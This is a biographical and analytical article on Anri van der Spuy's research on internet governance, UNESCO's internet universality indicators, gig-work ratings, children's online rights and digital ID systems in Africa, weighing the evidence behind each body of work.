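# Anri van der Spuy: career and work on digital policy and AI governance in Africa

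## Education, career and current roles

Anri van der Spuy is a South African lawyer and researcher who works on digital policy in Africa. Much of her writing is about the people who bear the risk when governments, donors and companies introduce digital technologies in the name of development. She has written for UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications) and Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation in Cape Town. In 2026 she is a visiting fellow at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE) and advises a data policy programme that the African Union Commission runs with the German government.

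Four terms recur in her work. Multistakeholder governance is rule-making in which governments, companies, civil society, engineers and academics take part. Data governance is the rules and institutions that determine who may collect, share and use data, and for what. A digital ID is a legal identity that an authority records and checks using digital data, often including biometrics such as fingerprints. Socio-digital inequality is unequal access to digital technologies, and unequal outcomes from them, that follow existing social inequalities. It covers people who have no connection and people who get online but fare worse because they lack skills or legal protection.

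### From law to internet policy

Van der Spuy earned a law degree (LLB), a BPhil honours degree in journalism and an MPhil in media, democracy and development at Stellenbosch University. She then worked as an attorney, according to GenderIT's biography, *Anri van der Spuy*. She also holds an MSc in media and communications governance from LSE, where she received a PhD in data, networks and society in 2023. Her supervisors were Robin Mansell, who writes on the economics of digital platforms, and Ellen Helsper, who studies digital inequality, according to LSE's current profile, *Anri van der Spuy*.

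She has written about internet policy since at least November 2013, when she began contributing to LSE's Media Policy Project blog. The early posts listed in LSE's older profile, *Anri Van der Spuy*, discuss contempt of court in the internet age and open justice in the case of the athlete Oscar Pistorius. By June 2014 she was writing about ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names. In 2015 she edited a series for the blog on the ten-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process on digital development. The series included posts by David Souter and Enrico Calandro, who both later became her co-authors.

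As an independent consultant, she worked for UN bodies, technical organisations such as the Internet Society and ICANN, and NGOs including the Association for Progressive Communications. In those years she collaborated most often with Souter. They wrote background papers on women's digital inclusion for the G20 process in 2018, and reports on the digital gender divide and on UNESCO's indicators for the internet.

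### Research ICT Africa

Research ICT Africa studies digital policy and regulation and takes its results to governments and regulators. For example, in *Research ICT Africa submission discussion document on cybersecurity*, Calandro asked South Africa's communications regulator to arrange an assessment of how well prepared the country was, and credited van der Spuy and Ian Brown with contributions and revisions. The organisation also works with other African institutions, such as the Kenyan research centre CIPIT, its partner in a project described in *Advancing the Governance of Data for Development in Africa*.

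Van der Spuy managed the organisation's Africa Digital Policy Project, became a doctoral fellow when she started her PhD, and is now a senior associate. Her closest collaborator there is Alison Gillwald, with whom she has written about gig work, the use of mobile phone data during the pandemic and, in 2024, a risk framework for digital development projects. Jamie Fuller, who co-wrote the framework, joined the organisation as a junior researcher and works on the governance of data, AI and digital public infrastructure, according to Daily Maverick's biographies of van der Spuy, Fuller and Gillwald.

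In 2018 Van der Spuy examined who should defend a country's networks when the government has the legitimacy to do it but companies have more of the money and expertise. Mauritius was an obvious place to study because the ITU had rated it the top African country in its 2017 cybersecurity index, and the country's national strategy for 2014–2019 aimed for a working partnership between the authorities and business. *Collaborative Cybersecurity* (Van der Spuy and Oolun, 2018), a set of slides for the UN's Internet Governance Forum, compared two phases of that partnership. In the first, the partners had fixed roles in a closed hierarchy, and some had more power than others. In the second, they dealt with one another more directly, shared information, and could adapt their roles as threats changed. Van der Spuy and Oolun preferred the second phase, though they warned that strong parties could still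 dominate it and that cloud computing and outside suppliers kept adding risks.

They also identified what they called a "digital divide paradox" in the case. Connecting more people is the standard remedy for digital exclusion, but each new connection increases exposure to cyberattacks, and many African countries had no cybersecurity strategy when their networks began to grow.

Van der Spuy, Calandro and Brown set out their policy advice in a brief for Research ICT Africa, *Collaborative cybersecurity* (2018). They called for cooperation among peers as well as between overseers and participants, and for a special effort to include civil society and marginalised communities, who are more exposed and find it harder to take part. They added that commercial interest should not be companies' main reason for joining. The advice is based on one country, the best-rated in Africa, so it is hard to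 tell how well it applies to states with weaker institutions. The slides compare ways of working together but do not measure whether attacks became rarer or less costly.

The following year she wrote about a different kind of security measure, the Christchurch Call, a voluntary pledge by governments and technology companies to act against terrorist and violent extremist content online. New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched it two months after a white supremacist killed 51 people in Christchurch on 15 March 2019 and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Senegal was the only African country among the signatories.

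Van der Spuy responded within days in the South African news outlet Daily Maverick, in *The Christchurch Call could potentially be used to clamp down* (2019). She agreed that large platforms should no longer regulate themselves, but she worried about how governments might use the fear of online harm. She wrote that in Africa this fear had too often been used to justify internet shutdowns or taxes on going online. Her specific example was Sri Lanka, whose government had blocked some social media after the 2019 Easter bombings. She did not name an African government that had done the same, or a provision of the Call that would permit a shutdown. The article is best read as a prediction of misuse, based on a pattern she assumed was already known.

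She also argued there, as she did again in her later work on risk, that people who have only recently come online, often with weaker literacy, are less able to recognise, check or report harmful content, so the same video can do them more damage. She recommended building skills and institutions around those users and avoiding hasty regulation. She later joined the advisory board of the Christchurch Call process.

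Her work on gig platforms, apps that match customers with workers for short jobs, started from a similar gap in protection. Fairwork, an initiative based at the Oxford Internet Institute, scores these platforms on how they treat workers. In April 2019, van der Spuy, Gillwald and three others introduced it to South African readers in *Fairwork exposes exploitation in gig economy amid regulatory vacuum*. The piece opens by describing a WhatsApp group where Uber drivers in Cape Town shared tips on cheap car washes and news of colleagues who had been stabbed, shot and murdered.

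That July she argued for the scores under her own name in Africa Portal's *Uber, uber on the wall, who's the fairest of them all?* (2019). Most platform owners deny that the people who find work through their apps are employees, so labour law does not protect them. Courts had done little to help, and legislation is slow. She argued that a published score works faster because it embarrasses a platform and gives customers a reason to choose its rival. In her view, Fairwork had arguably achieved what courts and regulation had not. The scores she reported ranged from 2 out of 10 for WumDrop to 8 for the freelance platform NoSweat, with Uber on 5 and Bolt on 4. NoSweat had introduced a grievance procedure and paid more than the minimum wage after workers' costs.

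A larger group developed the method. *The Fairwork Foundation*, by Graham, Woodcock and colleagues (2020), lists van der Spuy as the ninth of ten authors. They based their principles for decent platform work, which cover matters such as pay, conditions and contracts, on field research in India and South Africa. Fairwork (2023) later counted 50 ratings of 18 South African platforms and 24 changes in workers' favour. This supports her claim that scores can lead companies to change, but Fairwork itself counted the changes and credited them to its own research. Platforms can also reverse voluntary improvements, and drivers cannot enforce a score in court.

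### Children's rights and safety online

Van der Spuy worked on part of the process for General Comment 25, which the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child adopted in February 2021. The document gives the committee's interpretation of how the Convention on the Rights of the Child applies to the digital environment. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at LSE, was one of the lead drafters.

She welcomed the result in another article for Daily Maverick, *Children's rights need to be protected* (2021), but focused largely on children it might not reach. About a third of the world's internet users are children. In South Africa, though, only just over half of the population was online, and an estimated 13 million children went without adequate schooling when schools closed in the first wave of Covid-19. Those children urgently needed internet access, and she pointed to cheaper data, lower taxes on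 devices and public WiFi as measures that states could fund. She criticised the belief that solutions for poorer countries must be high-tech and imported.

Van der Spuy's article is also optimistic about the law, describing the general comment as having potentially binding authority. The obligation comes from the Convention, on which states must report regularly, and the comment guides its interpretation. The comment's effect therefore depends on whether governments act on the committee's interpretation, and van der Spuy noted that many earlier declarations on digital inequality had led to little.

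Her next work with Livingstone dealt with protection from abuse. Police, helplines, companies and researchers define child sexual exploitation differently. *Guiding principles for addressing technology-facilitated child sexual exploitation and abuse* (van der Spuy, Witting and colleagues, 2024) argues that these differences hinder an effective response. The six authors interviewed ten senior experts. Most came from the Global North, so the team consulted a wider group from both North and South in July 2024.

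The resulting principles are addressed to policymakers, researchers and practitioners. Decision-makers should listen to children, including victims, and use precise and consistent terms. They should consider context, because laws and cultures differ and abuse through technology is seldom separate from abuse elsewhere. They should also avoid blaming children, write policy that can adapt to new technology, and respect all of a child's rights, including privacy and freedom of expression. The team also changed its own wording, dropping the phrase "online" exploitation because "online" does not cover the range of devices and settings involved.

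The principles are part of a larger measurement project led by Amy Orben of the University of Cambridge and funded by REPHRAIN, a British research centre on privacy and online harm. According to REPHRAIN's *MEASURE-CSEA*, the project's two datasets are Disrupting Harm, which surveyed children in 12 low- and middle-income countries in 2020–2021, and Global Kids Online, which covers six such countries from 2016 to 2019. One part of the project looked for community and individual factors that predict harm and whether children report it. A second tested whether the survey questions measure what they should. Van der Spuy's part began as a plan to classify the risks but became a set of principles after the interviews showed how far experts disagreed.

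The best-known numbers from Disrupting Harm come from *Technology mediation in child sexual exploitation and abuse in Africa and Asia* (Ghai, Vuorre and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*. Van der Spuy is not among its eight authors, who include Livingstone and Orben. The paper analyses the answers of 11,912 internet-using children. About one in six reported at least one form of such abuse in a single year, and half of those had told nobody.

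### DataCipation and the African Union's data framework

As of June 2026, LSE lists van der Spuy as a visiting fellow at its Africa institute (FLIA), an independent consultant, and a digital policy adviser to DataCipation. The advisory work goes back some years, as it already appears in a REPHRAIN profile that describes her as a PhD researcher. DataCipation exists largely to implement the African Union's guidance document on data for its member states.

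The AU's Executive Council endorsed that guidance, the *AU Data Policy Framework*, in February 2022, but it is not binding. The African Union wants data to move between African countries so that firms can serve a continental market, and it wants people to keep their rights over data about them. It therefore recommends that each state pass a data protection law, fund an independent authority to enforce it, and ratify the AU's convention on cybersecurity and personal data. It also recommends that states adopt open data standards, let users move their data between providers, and make their competition, data and sector regulators work together. The framework includes digital ID in the basic infrastructure that states should improve.

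The drafters know that member states start from very different positions, and they expect most of this to come gradually. They argue that some steps, such as making regulators independent, do not depend on wealth. African states have mostly accepted the standards that others set for the global data economy, and the African Union also hopes that common positions will give them more bargaining power.

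GIZ, the German development agency, implements DataCipation with the African Union Commission. Germany and the European Union fund its €41.3 million budget. According to GIZ's factsheet *Harmonised and Inclusive Digital and Data Policies in Africa* (2024), support for the framework includes help with drafting regulation and strategies, and training for the people who must apply them. The programme works in 36 countries, according to GIZ's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and in 2025 it supported Burundi, the Democratic Republic of Congo, The Gambia, Lesotho, Mozambique and Sierra Leone with national data frameworks.

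Nanfuka (2025), in *How CIPESA Is Supporting Harmonised Data Governance in African Countries*, reports that more than 60 people from government, civil society, universities and business met in July 2025 to compare Lesotho's draft data policy with the AU framework. They revised the draft, and a meeting under the responsible ministry validated it in October. CIPESA, a digital policy organisation that worked alongside DataCipation, also trained judges of the East African Court of Justice, who may one day have to rule on data governance.

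GIZ's *From Policy to Practice* (2026) concedes that digital services and data protection policies often advance faster than the authorities responsible for them. For this reason, DataCipation helped bring regulators from seven countries to Nairobi in June 2026 to learn how Kenya applies its law. DataCipation also faces a political difficulty, because it depends on European money and works to align African rules with those of the EU, while the African Union advises its members to choose politically neutral partners and guard national ownership of their data policies. GIZ's programme head, Franz von Weizsäcker, calls the alignment a "win-win" that gives European traders predictable law and African economies capital, though a government that wants different rules from Europe's may disagree.

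Van der Spuy is closely connected to this work, but she did not write the framework. The African Union thanks both GIZ and Research ICT Africa for financial and technical support in preparing it, and does not name her among the individual contributors. Her post may have changed since the summer. GIZ gives July 2026 as the end of DataCipation's term, but ECA (2026), the UN's economic commission for Africa, reported from Douala that GIZ was still helping Central African states with the framework that September. *From Norms to Governance*, her forthcoming working paper with D. Karunda and D. Orr, is about how data governance in Africa is being negotiated through the framework, which is promoted by a programme she has advised.

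## Internet governance studies for UNESCO and the ITU

Engineers largely ran the early internet. As economies came to depend on it, governments, companies and campaigners wanted a say in its rules. At the UN's World Summit on the Information Society (2003–2005) they disagreed over whether states or private bodies should regulate it, and multistakeholder governance won support as a middle way. The summit also led to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN conference where these groups discuss internet policy. A decade later UNESCO commissioned van der Spuy to study how the approach had developed and worked in practice.

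### What if we all governed the Internet?

She wrote the resulting 108-page study, UNESCO's *What if We All Governed the Internet?* (2017), alone. In a synopsis for LSE's Media Policy Project blog, van der Spuy listed the questions behind it. Who has a legitimate stake in governing the internet? What happens when some participants become too powerful? How do multistakeholder processes relate to those in which only governments negotiate? Does taking part give companies cover for avoiding accountability, or does it protect the internet from capture by governments? She reviewed the literature published since the summit's first phase in 2003 and examined four cases, from Kenya, Brazil, South Korea and the IGF itself. *Putting the Multistakeholder model to work* (De Guzman, 2018), a set of slides for the Internet Society, describes the same four cases step by step.

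The Kenya ICT Action Network (KICTANet) began in 2004 as a loose alliance, with help from a British aid programme. In 2005, a newly created ministry invited it to review a draft communications policy. The network collected comments by email, held a national workshop and submitted a joint response, which the ministry worked into the policy it adopted in 2006. After that, the government turned to KICTANet whenever it had to consult the public. De Guzman also reports that only about 50 people were active on the network's mailing list, that newcomers could find the regulars intimidating, and that companies preferred to negotiate with the government directly.

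In Brazil, a 1999 cybercrime bill would have criminalised some common online activities. Critics stopped it, and the dispute showed that the country had no law protecting civil rights online. In 2009 the Ministry of Justice and a university centre asked the public to comment on a paper about those rights, drafted a bill from the replies, and put the draft out for a second round of comments. The consultations drew about 2,000 substantive comments, which changed later drafts. The bill reached Congress in 2011 and stalled there. It moved again only after Edward Snowden disclosed mass surveillance in 2013, and President Dilma Rousseff signed it, as the Marco Civil da Internet, in 2014. Participants had much less influence once the bill was in Congress, where they depended on the politicians who backed it.

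The South Korean case was a lawsuit against a rule that required web portals to verify the identity of anyone who wanted to post. The rule took effect in 2007, and in 2009 the country extended it to all services with at least 100,000 visitors a day. Opponents divided the work. Engineers explained why sites could not identify users reliably, businesses supplied figures on the cost of storing the data safely, and civil society groups wrote about anonymity and free expression. The opponents went to the Constitutional Court in 2010. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of 35 million users from a popular portal, and in 2012 the court unanimously struck down the rule.

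The fourth case, the IGF's best practice forum on gender, worked on online abuse of women in 2015 and on women's access to the internet in 2016. Volunteers gathered evidence through surveys, calls and shared documents, and the published reports recorded how the editors had handled each comment and why. Trolls attacked participants on Twitter, and some hostile visitors joined meetings under false names. Large internet companies had little reason to take part, so participants could end up hearing only views like their own.

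The study's cases were chosen as successes, so they cannot show how often such processes fail. *Towards Meaningful Multistakeholder Mechanisms in Internet Governance* (2017), UNESCO's report of the study's launch, calls them "good practices". According to UNESCO's notice for the same event, the publication was supported by ICANN and the Internet Society, which both advocate the multistakeholder model. In Kenya, Brazil and South Korea, a ministry, legislature or court could turn the participants' work into policy or law. The gender forum had no such authority, and its effect is harder to trace. Jac SM Kee of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC) said at the launch that the forum had helped people to recognise online violence against women as a problem.

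Van der Spuy argued that governments and companies were both putting the model under strain. Governments were seeking more control over the internet, while companies either stayed away from shared forums or took part without much openness, which made the forums less legitimate and efficient. The cases support her point about companies. Kenyan firms went straight to the ministry, and the large platforms mostly ignored the gender forum. Businesses did take part in South Korea, where the identity rule was costing them money.

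She concluded that the approach should adapt now that far more people depend on the internet. The study ends with the values that effective processes share, recommendations for supporting them, and draft principles and indicators for UNESCO to develop further. In slides that draw on the same cases, De Guzman similarly advises organisers to involve affected people from the start, pay for those who cannot afford to attend, protect participants from abuse, and tell them what became of their contributions.

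### The case against, and the tokenism paper

Critics doubt that better organisation would be enough. Hofmann (2020), in *The Multistakeholder Concept as Narrative*, notes that most empirical case studies of multistakeholder arrangements report disappointing results. She cites a survey of partnerships for sustainable development, which found that most had neither produced new global norms nor done much to include marginalised groups. She also doubts the model's assumption that, in the right setting, people with strong interests will set them aside and listen to one another. Including everyone gives a process legitimacy, so organisations feel pressure to join, and those that have joined are less free to criticise the outcome. She argues that the idea stays popular despite the evidence against it because it promises to extend democracy beyond national borders.

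Much of that evidence comes from environmental policy and may not fully apply to the internet, where private companies own and run most of the infrastructure and governments cannot easily make rules without them. The objection about diverging interests is still serious for van der Spuy's cases. South Korea's coalition worked because its members wanted the same result for different reasons, and none of the four cases shows a powerful company giving up something valuable because a forum asked it to. At the launch, Grace Githaiga of KICTANet said that people should keep their expectations realistic.

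Van der Spuy returned to the problem with Pablo Agüera Reneses, a fellow at Research ICT Africa. Anriette Esterhuysen, who chaired the IGF's advisory group in 2020, had noticed that people kept calling for a more inclusive forum without citing evidence about who attended. The forum's statistics helped little because they grouped participants by region, so rich and poor Asian countries were counted together. Research ICT Africa took on the analysis, and van der Spuy led it.

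In *Beyond Multistakeholder Tokenism*, Van der Spuy and Agüera Reneses (2021) used registrations for the annual meetings from 2006 to 2019 and the archives of four mailing lists on which people work between meetings. They asked the UN for its records of physical attendance but did not get them.

Attendance rose from just over 1,600 in 2006 to nearly 3,700 in 2019, and women's share of participants rose from 30% to 42%. Civil society was the largest group in almost every year with available figures. The choice of host country had little effect on total attendance but a large effect on where participants came from, because each meeting drew heavily on its own region. People from the UN's list of least developed countries made up about 5% of participants each year from 2015, down from 8% in 2009.

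The mailing lists looked less open than the meetings. On each of the four lists, between 78% and 96% of subscribers had sent nothing in the latest year. Only 16 people had ever sent more than 20 messages in a single year, and most of them were IGF staff. Staff sent 46.55% of all messages. The paper's executive summary overstates this by describing the majority of participants as staff, since outsiders sent slightly more than half of the emails. The staff count also included anyone who had ever worked for the IGF, including interns and former consultants, and managing the lists is part of the staff's job. A high share of staff messages could therefore mean that outsiders had lost interest, or just that staff were sending routine messages such as meeting reminders.

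Van der Spuy and Agüera Reneses called their findings provisional and would not say whether the forum was inclusive enough. The records did not cover disability or language, or distinguish people who spoke in sessions from those who came to lobby. The pair asked the IGF to reconcile its sets of registration data after each meeting, keep its forms consistent from year to year, and give researchers access to anonymised records. They also wanted a working group to track participation and questioned whether the usual categories (government, business, civil society) were still adequate. They defined a stakeholder as anyone with a genuine interest in a particular issue, a definition from van der Spuy's earlier work. By that definition, a forum can include every category and still lack trade unionists, environmental specialists, or people from countries such as China and Iran where other views of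 the internet prevail.

They defended the ideal with an argument from Hofmann's earlier writing that participants who believe in a story of inclusion will try to make it come true, so the story can be useful even while it is partly false. Better records would let outsiders check whether that is happening. But attendance figures don't measure influence, and critics mainly object that powerful participants get their way whoever else is present. To test that, a researcher would have to follow particular proposals and see whose objections changed them, which the gender forum's log of comments makes possible on a small scale. Tjahja, Meyer and Shahin (2021) studied a related question, how people at the IGF move from one stakeholder group to another.

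### UNESCO's Internet Universality Indicators

The draft indicators in the 2017 study contributed to a larger project. UNESCO's concept of Internet Universality holds that the internet should respect human rights, be open, be accessible to all, and have multistakeholder participation in its governance. UNESCO calls these four principles ROAM. To measure how far a country follows them, it commissioned a set of indicators from a group of organisations that the APC coordinated. Souter led the research, and he and van der Spuy wrote the framework that UNESCO (2019) published.

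UNESCO's internet universality framework is divided into categories, then themes, then questions, and each question has one or more indicators that provide evidence for an answer. Each ROAM principle is a category. A fifth category covers subjects that cut across the principles, such as gender, children and security, and a sixth covers background facts about the country. Research ICT Africa's *UNESCO publishes internet universality framework* (2019) lists 25 themes, 124 questions and 303 indicators. A team with little time or money can use just the 109 "core" indicators.

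One indicator, in the accessibility category's theme on content and language, is the share of the population whose main language and script are available on leading online services. A research team would first decide which services count as leading, then check which languages each one offers, and then use a census to add up the speakers. Suppose that 40% of a country's people mainly speak one language, 35% a second and 25% a third, and that the main services offer only the first two. The result would be 75%, and the government could work on reaching the remaining 25%. But the figure depends heavily on which services the team chooses. When UNESCO consulted on the indicators again in 2024, John (2024), in *UNESCO Consultation 27 June*, a message to an ICANN mailing list, took the wording to cover web content but not domain names or email addresses. On that reading, a person could count as served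 while being unable to use an email address in their own script.

The consultation on the first version of the indicators ran from March 2017 to September 2018, with 46 events in 36 countries, contributions from 66 member states and more than 300 written submissions. Participants discussed general principles first and then a draft. Global Partners Digital (2018), for example, responded to the draft by correcting its terminology and suggesting extra themes and questions. According to Souter's account for APC, the team tested the indicators in four countries and piloted them in Brazil, Thailand and Senegal. Research ICT Africa carried out the tests and pilots in Senegal and Nigeria.

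UNESCO's framework is for use within a country and, in its words, "not designed or suited to rank countries". This is partly because teams choose among the indicators according to the evidence they can find, so two countries' results may be based on quite different evidence. There is also a political reason, since a government is more likely to give researchers access to its files if they will not rank it last. But without a ranking, a government can ignore a bad result with few consequences. Van der Spuy had praised Fairwork's scores for gig platforms because they embarrassed companies into changing, a kind of pressure that UNESCO's indicators give up in return for governments' cooperation.

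Research ICT Africa welcomed the framework but worried that African states lacked both the data and the capacity to use it properly. It hoped the indicators would encourage governments to invest in collecting more data. Souter has said the long list of indicators was partly a response to this problem, since a researcher who finds no figures for one indicator can try another or rely on expert judgement. An assessment can therefore continue despite missing data, but the results are least certain for the countries with the weakest statistics.

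### The 2024 revision

UNESCO launched a second version of the framework at the IGF in Riyadh on 15 December 2024. Teams that had used the first version had complained about its length. Tawfik Jelassi, the UNESCO official in charge of the work, said the new version had 63% fewer questions and 56% fewer indicators, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #191 High-Level Launch* (2024). Webber (2024), in *Launch of revised framework*, counts 88 core indicators, down from 109. Research teams must now also answer a few specific questions and make recommendations that a government could realistically carry out. Souter said at the launch that he wanted them to analyse a country's internet and not just tick boxes.

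The cross-cutting category gained new material on AI and on the environment, including energy use and waste. Souter described AI as an opportunity for development that also creates new governance problems, because its effects are uncertain and carry risks that countries need to assess. He also asked how anyone could assess accountability in complex AI systems, a question future revisions will have to address. Children's rights also received more attention, and Souter credited General Comment 25, the UN document van der Spuy had worked on, with improving that debate. Jelassi thanked Souter and the Brazilian research centre Cetic.br for the revision. Van der Spuy is credited on the 2019 version.

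By then 40 countries had used the indicators. Jelassi gave the regional breakdown in a session transcribed by the IGF (2024): 17 in Africa, 12 in Asia and the Pacific, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, three in Europe and three among the Arab states. Poor data had therefore not stopped African governments from using the indicators, though the count doesn't measure the quality of their assessments. Jelassi's best examples of results were Argentina, where the research team later drafted a data protection bill, and Senegal, where the assessment helped with the national digital strategy.

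At the same session, a colleague who had run assessments in Cameroon, Burundi and the two Congos described more basic obstacles. Political will was often missing, the different groups did not trust one another, and in some countries civil society had little room to operate. Many governments still thought UNESCO was going to rank them. Each assessment is supposed to have an advisory board drawn from government, business, universities and civil society, so the method requires from the start some of the cooperation it is meant to measure. Assessments are therefore hardest to carry out where cooperation is weakest, which is probably also where they are most needed.

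### The digital gender divide

In 2017 Van der Spuy and Souter also contributed to a report on the digital gender divide for the Broadband Commission, which the ITU and UNESCO had set up to promote internet access. The report, published by the ITU, urged governments, companies and development organisations to collect separate data on women and men, and to build women's needs into digital strategies and budgets. It also asked them to address barriers that keep women offline, such as cost, lack of skills, threats and a shortage of relevant content. Their background papers for the G20 followed in 2018.

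## Digital identity systems in ten African countries

Women in Africa are less likely than men to be online or to have identity documents. According to *Towards the Evaluation of Socio-Digital ID Ecosystems in Africa* (van der Spuy, Bhandari and colleagues, 2021), the share of adults in sub-Saharan Africa with an ID was almost 10 percentage points lower among women than among men. About 500 million people on the continent had neither a birth certificate nor a national ID. Many governments hope to close these gaps with digital ID, and the report compares ten of their approaches.

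### How a foundational digital ID works

A foundational ID, such as a national identity card, is general proof of identity, while a functional ID, such as a voter's card, serves a single purpose. To enrol someone in a foundational digital system, an official records basic facts such as name, sex, and date and place of birth, usually from a birth certificate. If the system is biometric, the official also takes fingerprints, a photograph of the face or a scan of the iris. The authority stores this information in a register under a unique number and often issues a card.

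The checks come later, for example when the person opens a bank account. For authentication, she gives her number and puts a finger on a reader, and software compares the print with the stored one. The bank then decides what she may do, which is authorisation. She can fail at any stage. Without a birth certificate she may be unable to enrol, and if manual work or age has worn down her fingerprints, the reader may not match them. The check may also need electricity or a connection that her village lacks. How much a failure affects her depends on whether the bank accepts other proof.

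Governments expect digital ID to make welfare payments more efficient, clean up voters' rolls, and help banks and phone companies verify customers. It can also earn money, as in Tanzania, where the ID authority began charging organisations 500 shillings (about 22 US cents) per query and its revenue reportedly grew by 177%. Donors are working towards the UN development goal of legal identity for all by 2030. In *Introducing the ‘Digital ID Dispatches from Africa’ series* (June 2021), van der Spuy wrote that some global funders also hope to get more value from Africa's free trade area, where firms will need to identify customers across borders.

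### The study and its fifteen tests

Research ICT Africa and the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), an Indian research organisation, ran the study in 2020 and 2021 with funding from Omidyar Network. It covered Ghana, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Zimbabwe. Local researchers, including lawyers, a journalist and telecoms specialists, wrote a case study on each country. Only some of them had worked on digital ID before. The two organisations trained the researchers, met with them every two weeks and reviewed their drafts, but did not check their findings.

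All ten used a framework that CIS had developed to assess Aadhaar, India's national biometric ID. It has fifteen tests in three groups:

- Six tests of legal basis ask whether a proper law authorises the system, whether it has a legitimate aim, who may use the data and for what, how people can complain, who is accountable, and what prevents "mission creep", the gradual spread of an ID to new uses.
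- Five tests of rights ask whether the intrusion on privacy is necessary and proportionate, whether the state collects only the data it needs, who can see it, whom the system excludes, and whether there are good grounds for making it compulsory.
- Four tests of risk ask whether anyone assessed the risks, whether the law treats riskier uses differently, whether safeguards match the danger, and whether the state can restrict a use that proves harmful.

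The organisers chose the countries for their variety and warned that they were not directly comparable. The study also tested whether the framework suited African conditions.

### South Africa under the tests

Gabriella Razzano's *Digital Identity in South Africa* applied the framework to a country with long experience of biometrics. Van der Spuy was one of its four reviewers. South Africa was gradually replacing its green paper ID book with a smart card that stores the holder's face and fingerprints.

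The system has a clear legal basis in the Identification Act of 1997, which lets the Department of Home Affairs keep a population register and take fingerprints from people aged 16 and over. The act is weaker on the other legal tests. It restricts access to the register, but the department's director-general can release data in the public interest and does not have to publish the decision. Nobody has to tell people when their records are viewed, and the act does not mention mission creep.

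A later privacy law, the Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013, fills some of these gaps. Public bodies and companies must limit the data they process and notify people of breaches, and an Information Regulator hears complaints. But the law took full effect only in July 2021, as Razzano was finishing her study, so she could not say how well it worked. Home Affairs admitted that its practice of "dumping" data on other government systems broke the privacy rules.

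Razzano's best example of a rights problem is the 13-digit ID number. The first six digits are the holder's date of birth, the seventh shows whether they are registered as male or female, and the eleventh shows their citizenship. Anyone who sees the number learns all three, and it has no option for people who are neither male nor female. The department has proposed a random number instead.

The register also left people out. Birth registration depended on the parents' status, which caused problems for abandoned children, the children of non-citizens and some border communities. Everyone must still apply for an ID at 16, and anyone who ignores a written request to apply can face a fine and up to 12 months in prison. Razzano found no sign that the state often enforces this.

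She covered two of the four risk tests. The privacy law sets stricter rules for biometric and children's data, but she found little evidence that officials had assessed risks before designing the system. Her evidence was mostly laws, policies and parliamentary records, so the case shows more about the rules than about how they affect people. It does show that good privacy law solves only part of the problem, because it can stop an official from misusing a fingerprint but does not help someone who never received a birth certificate.

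### Findings across the ten countries

Several of the systems grew out of colonial controls. In Kenya, African males over 16 had to wear their identity papers around their necks in a metal container, the *kipande*. Officials sorted people into ethnic groups, misclassifying some clans and omitting others. Kenya's new digital system left many of the old registration problems in place. Members of minorities such as the Nubians still had to go before vetting committees whose procedures were unclear.

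In almost every country, private companies could use some of the ID data, often under agreements that the public could not read. A parliamentary report in Tanzania found that the ID authority had given 41 companies and 26 public institutions access to its database without the required paperwork. Uganda and Zimbabwe had opaque contracts with Russian and Chinese companies for vehicle tracking and facial recognition, technologies that could be combined with ID data for surveillance. With so many parties involved, it is hard to say who is responsible for a failure, a problem van der Spuy discussed in her PhD thesis.

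Public institutions were often too weak to supervise these identity systems. Lesotho had a data protection law but had not set up the regulator to enforce it, and the department that ran the register also decided who could use it. In 2018 ID services there stopped because the government had not paid the company that operated the platform. They stopped again over unpaid fees in 2019.

The joint report also criticises donors and development banks for treating digitisation as a cure-all, but it offers less evidence for this. The Kenyan researcher wrote that outside partners drive her country's ID policy. However, the report does not trace how any one donor shaped a specific system.

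Exclusion appeared in all ten case studies. Ugandan officials turned away old people whose fingerprints the machines could not read, and the health ministry planned to give Covid-19 vaccines only to people with national IDs, but dropped the plan after a public outcry. In Zimbabwe, an estimated 300,000 people in the Matabeleland provinces lacked documents because their parents had died in the massacres that followed independence. Lesotho gave refugees no ID at all. Only a few governments had tried to prevent such problems. Tanzania, for example, takes other biometrics when the usual ones do not register. Nigeria thoroughly assessed the privacy risks before it introduced its system, but not the risk of exclusion.

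The summary is sometimes harsher than the studies behind it. Van der Spuy and colleagues write that every local researcher found the intrusions on privacy disproportionate to the benefits. Razzano, however, thought that the ID number revealed too much but that full compliance with the privacy law would help make the system proportionate.

### An African agenda

The joint report recommends that governments always offer a non-digital alternative and avoid making digital ID compulsory. They should have separate, independent regulators for data protection and for identity, and publish the terms on which companies get data. It also recommends that donors work with local partners and stop importing foreign "best practice". Above all, everyone involved should help design and govern these systems, especially the intended beneficiaries and the people ID systems tend to leave out. This applies the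 multistakeholder approach of van der Spuy's internet governance work to a field where it was still rare.

The joint report also says that African countries could learn from one another. In her own closing essay, published with the report in November 2021, van der Spuy called for "an African agenda for digital identity, defined by Africans". She wanted it to draw on African experience rather than the "much touted" examples of Estonia and India. She hoped the identity framework the African Union was then drafting could be a step towards that agenda, if enough people had a say. She also wanted users involved from the first stage of design.

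This conflicts somewhat with the study's method, since the framework came from India and she had promised lessons from Aadhaar in her opening essay in June. But the framework was a checklist for finding faults, not a system to copy, and the local researchers were asked what it had missed. A harder question is which Africans would define the agenda. Many of the faults in the case studies came from African ministers with wide discretion or from agencies that supervised themselves, and replacing foreign advisers would not correct those. Involving users, as she demands, would address them more directly, but the study includes no example of a country that had done so from the start.

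### South Africa's planned digital ID

In February 2025, President Cyril Ramaphosa promised South Africans a new digital identity system. Van der Spuy, Jamie Fuller and Alison Gillwald responded the following week in the Daily Maverick article *SA’s digital IDs*. They welcomed the prospect of shorter queues at Home Affairs and conceded that digital ID can save money. The World Bank estimates that Uganda saves about $7 million a year by checking its civil servants against the national ID database. Malawi reportedly saved $44 million by merging voter registration with its national ID.

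They weighed this against the harm to people whom such systems had shut out. Uganda's system had reportedly barred many women and older people from public services. Van der Spuy's opening essay of 2021 had quoted a report that up to a third of the country's adults were excluded. In South Africa, the social security agency introduced a biometric check for welfare grants in 2024 that wrongly cut off hundreds of very poor people who could not complete the online process. Those cut off were a tiny share of the more than 17 million South Africans who depend on grants, but each lost money they lived on. They wrote that India's Aadhaar system had solved serious identification problems but had also excluded some people and made surveillance easier.

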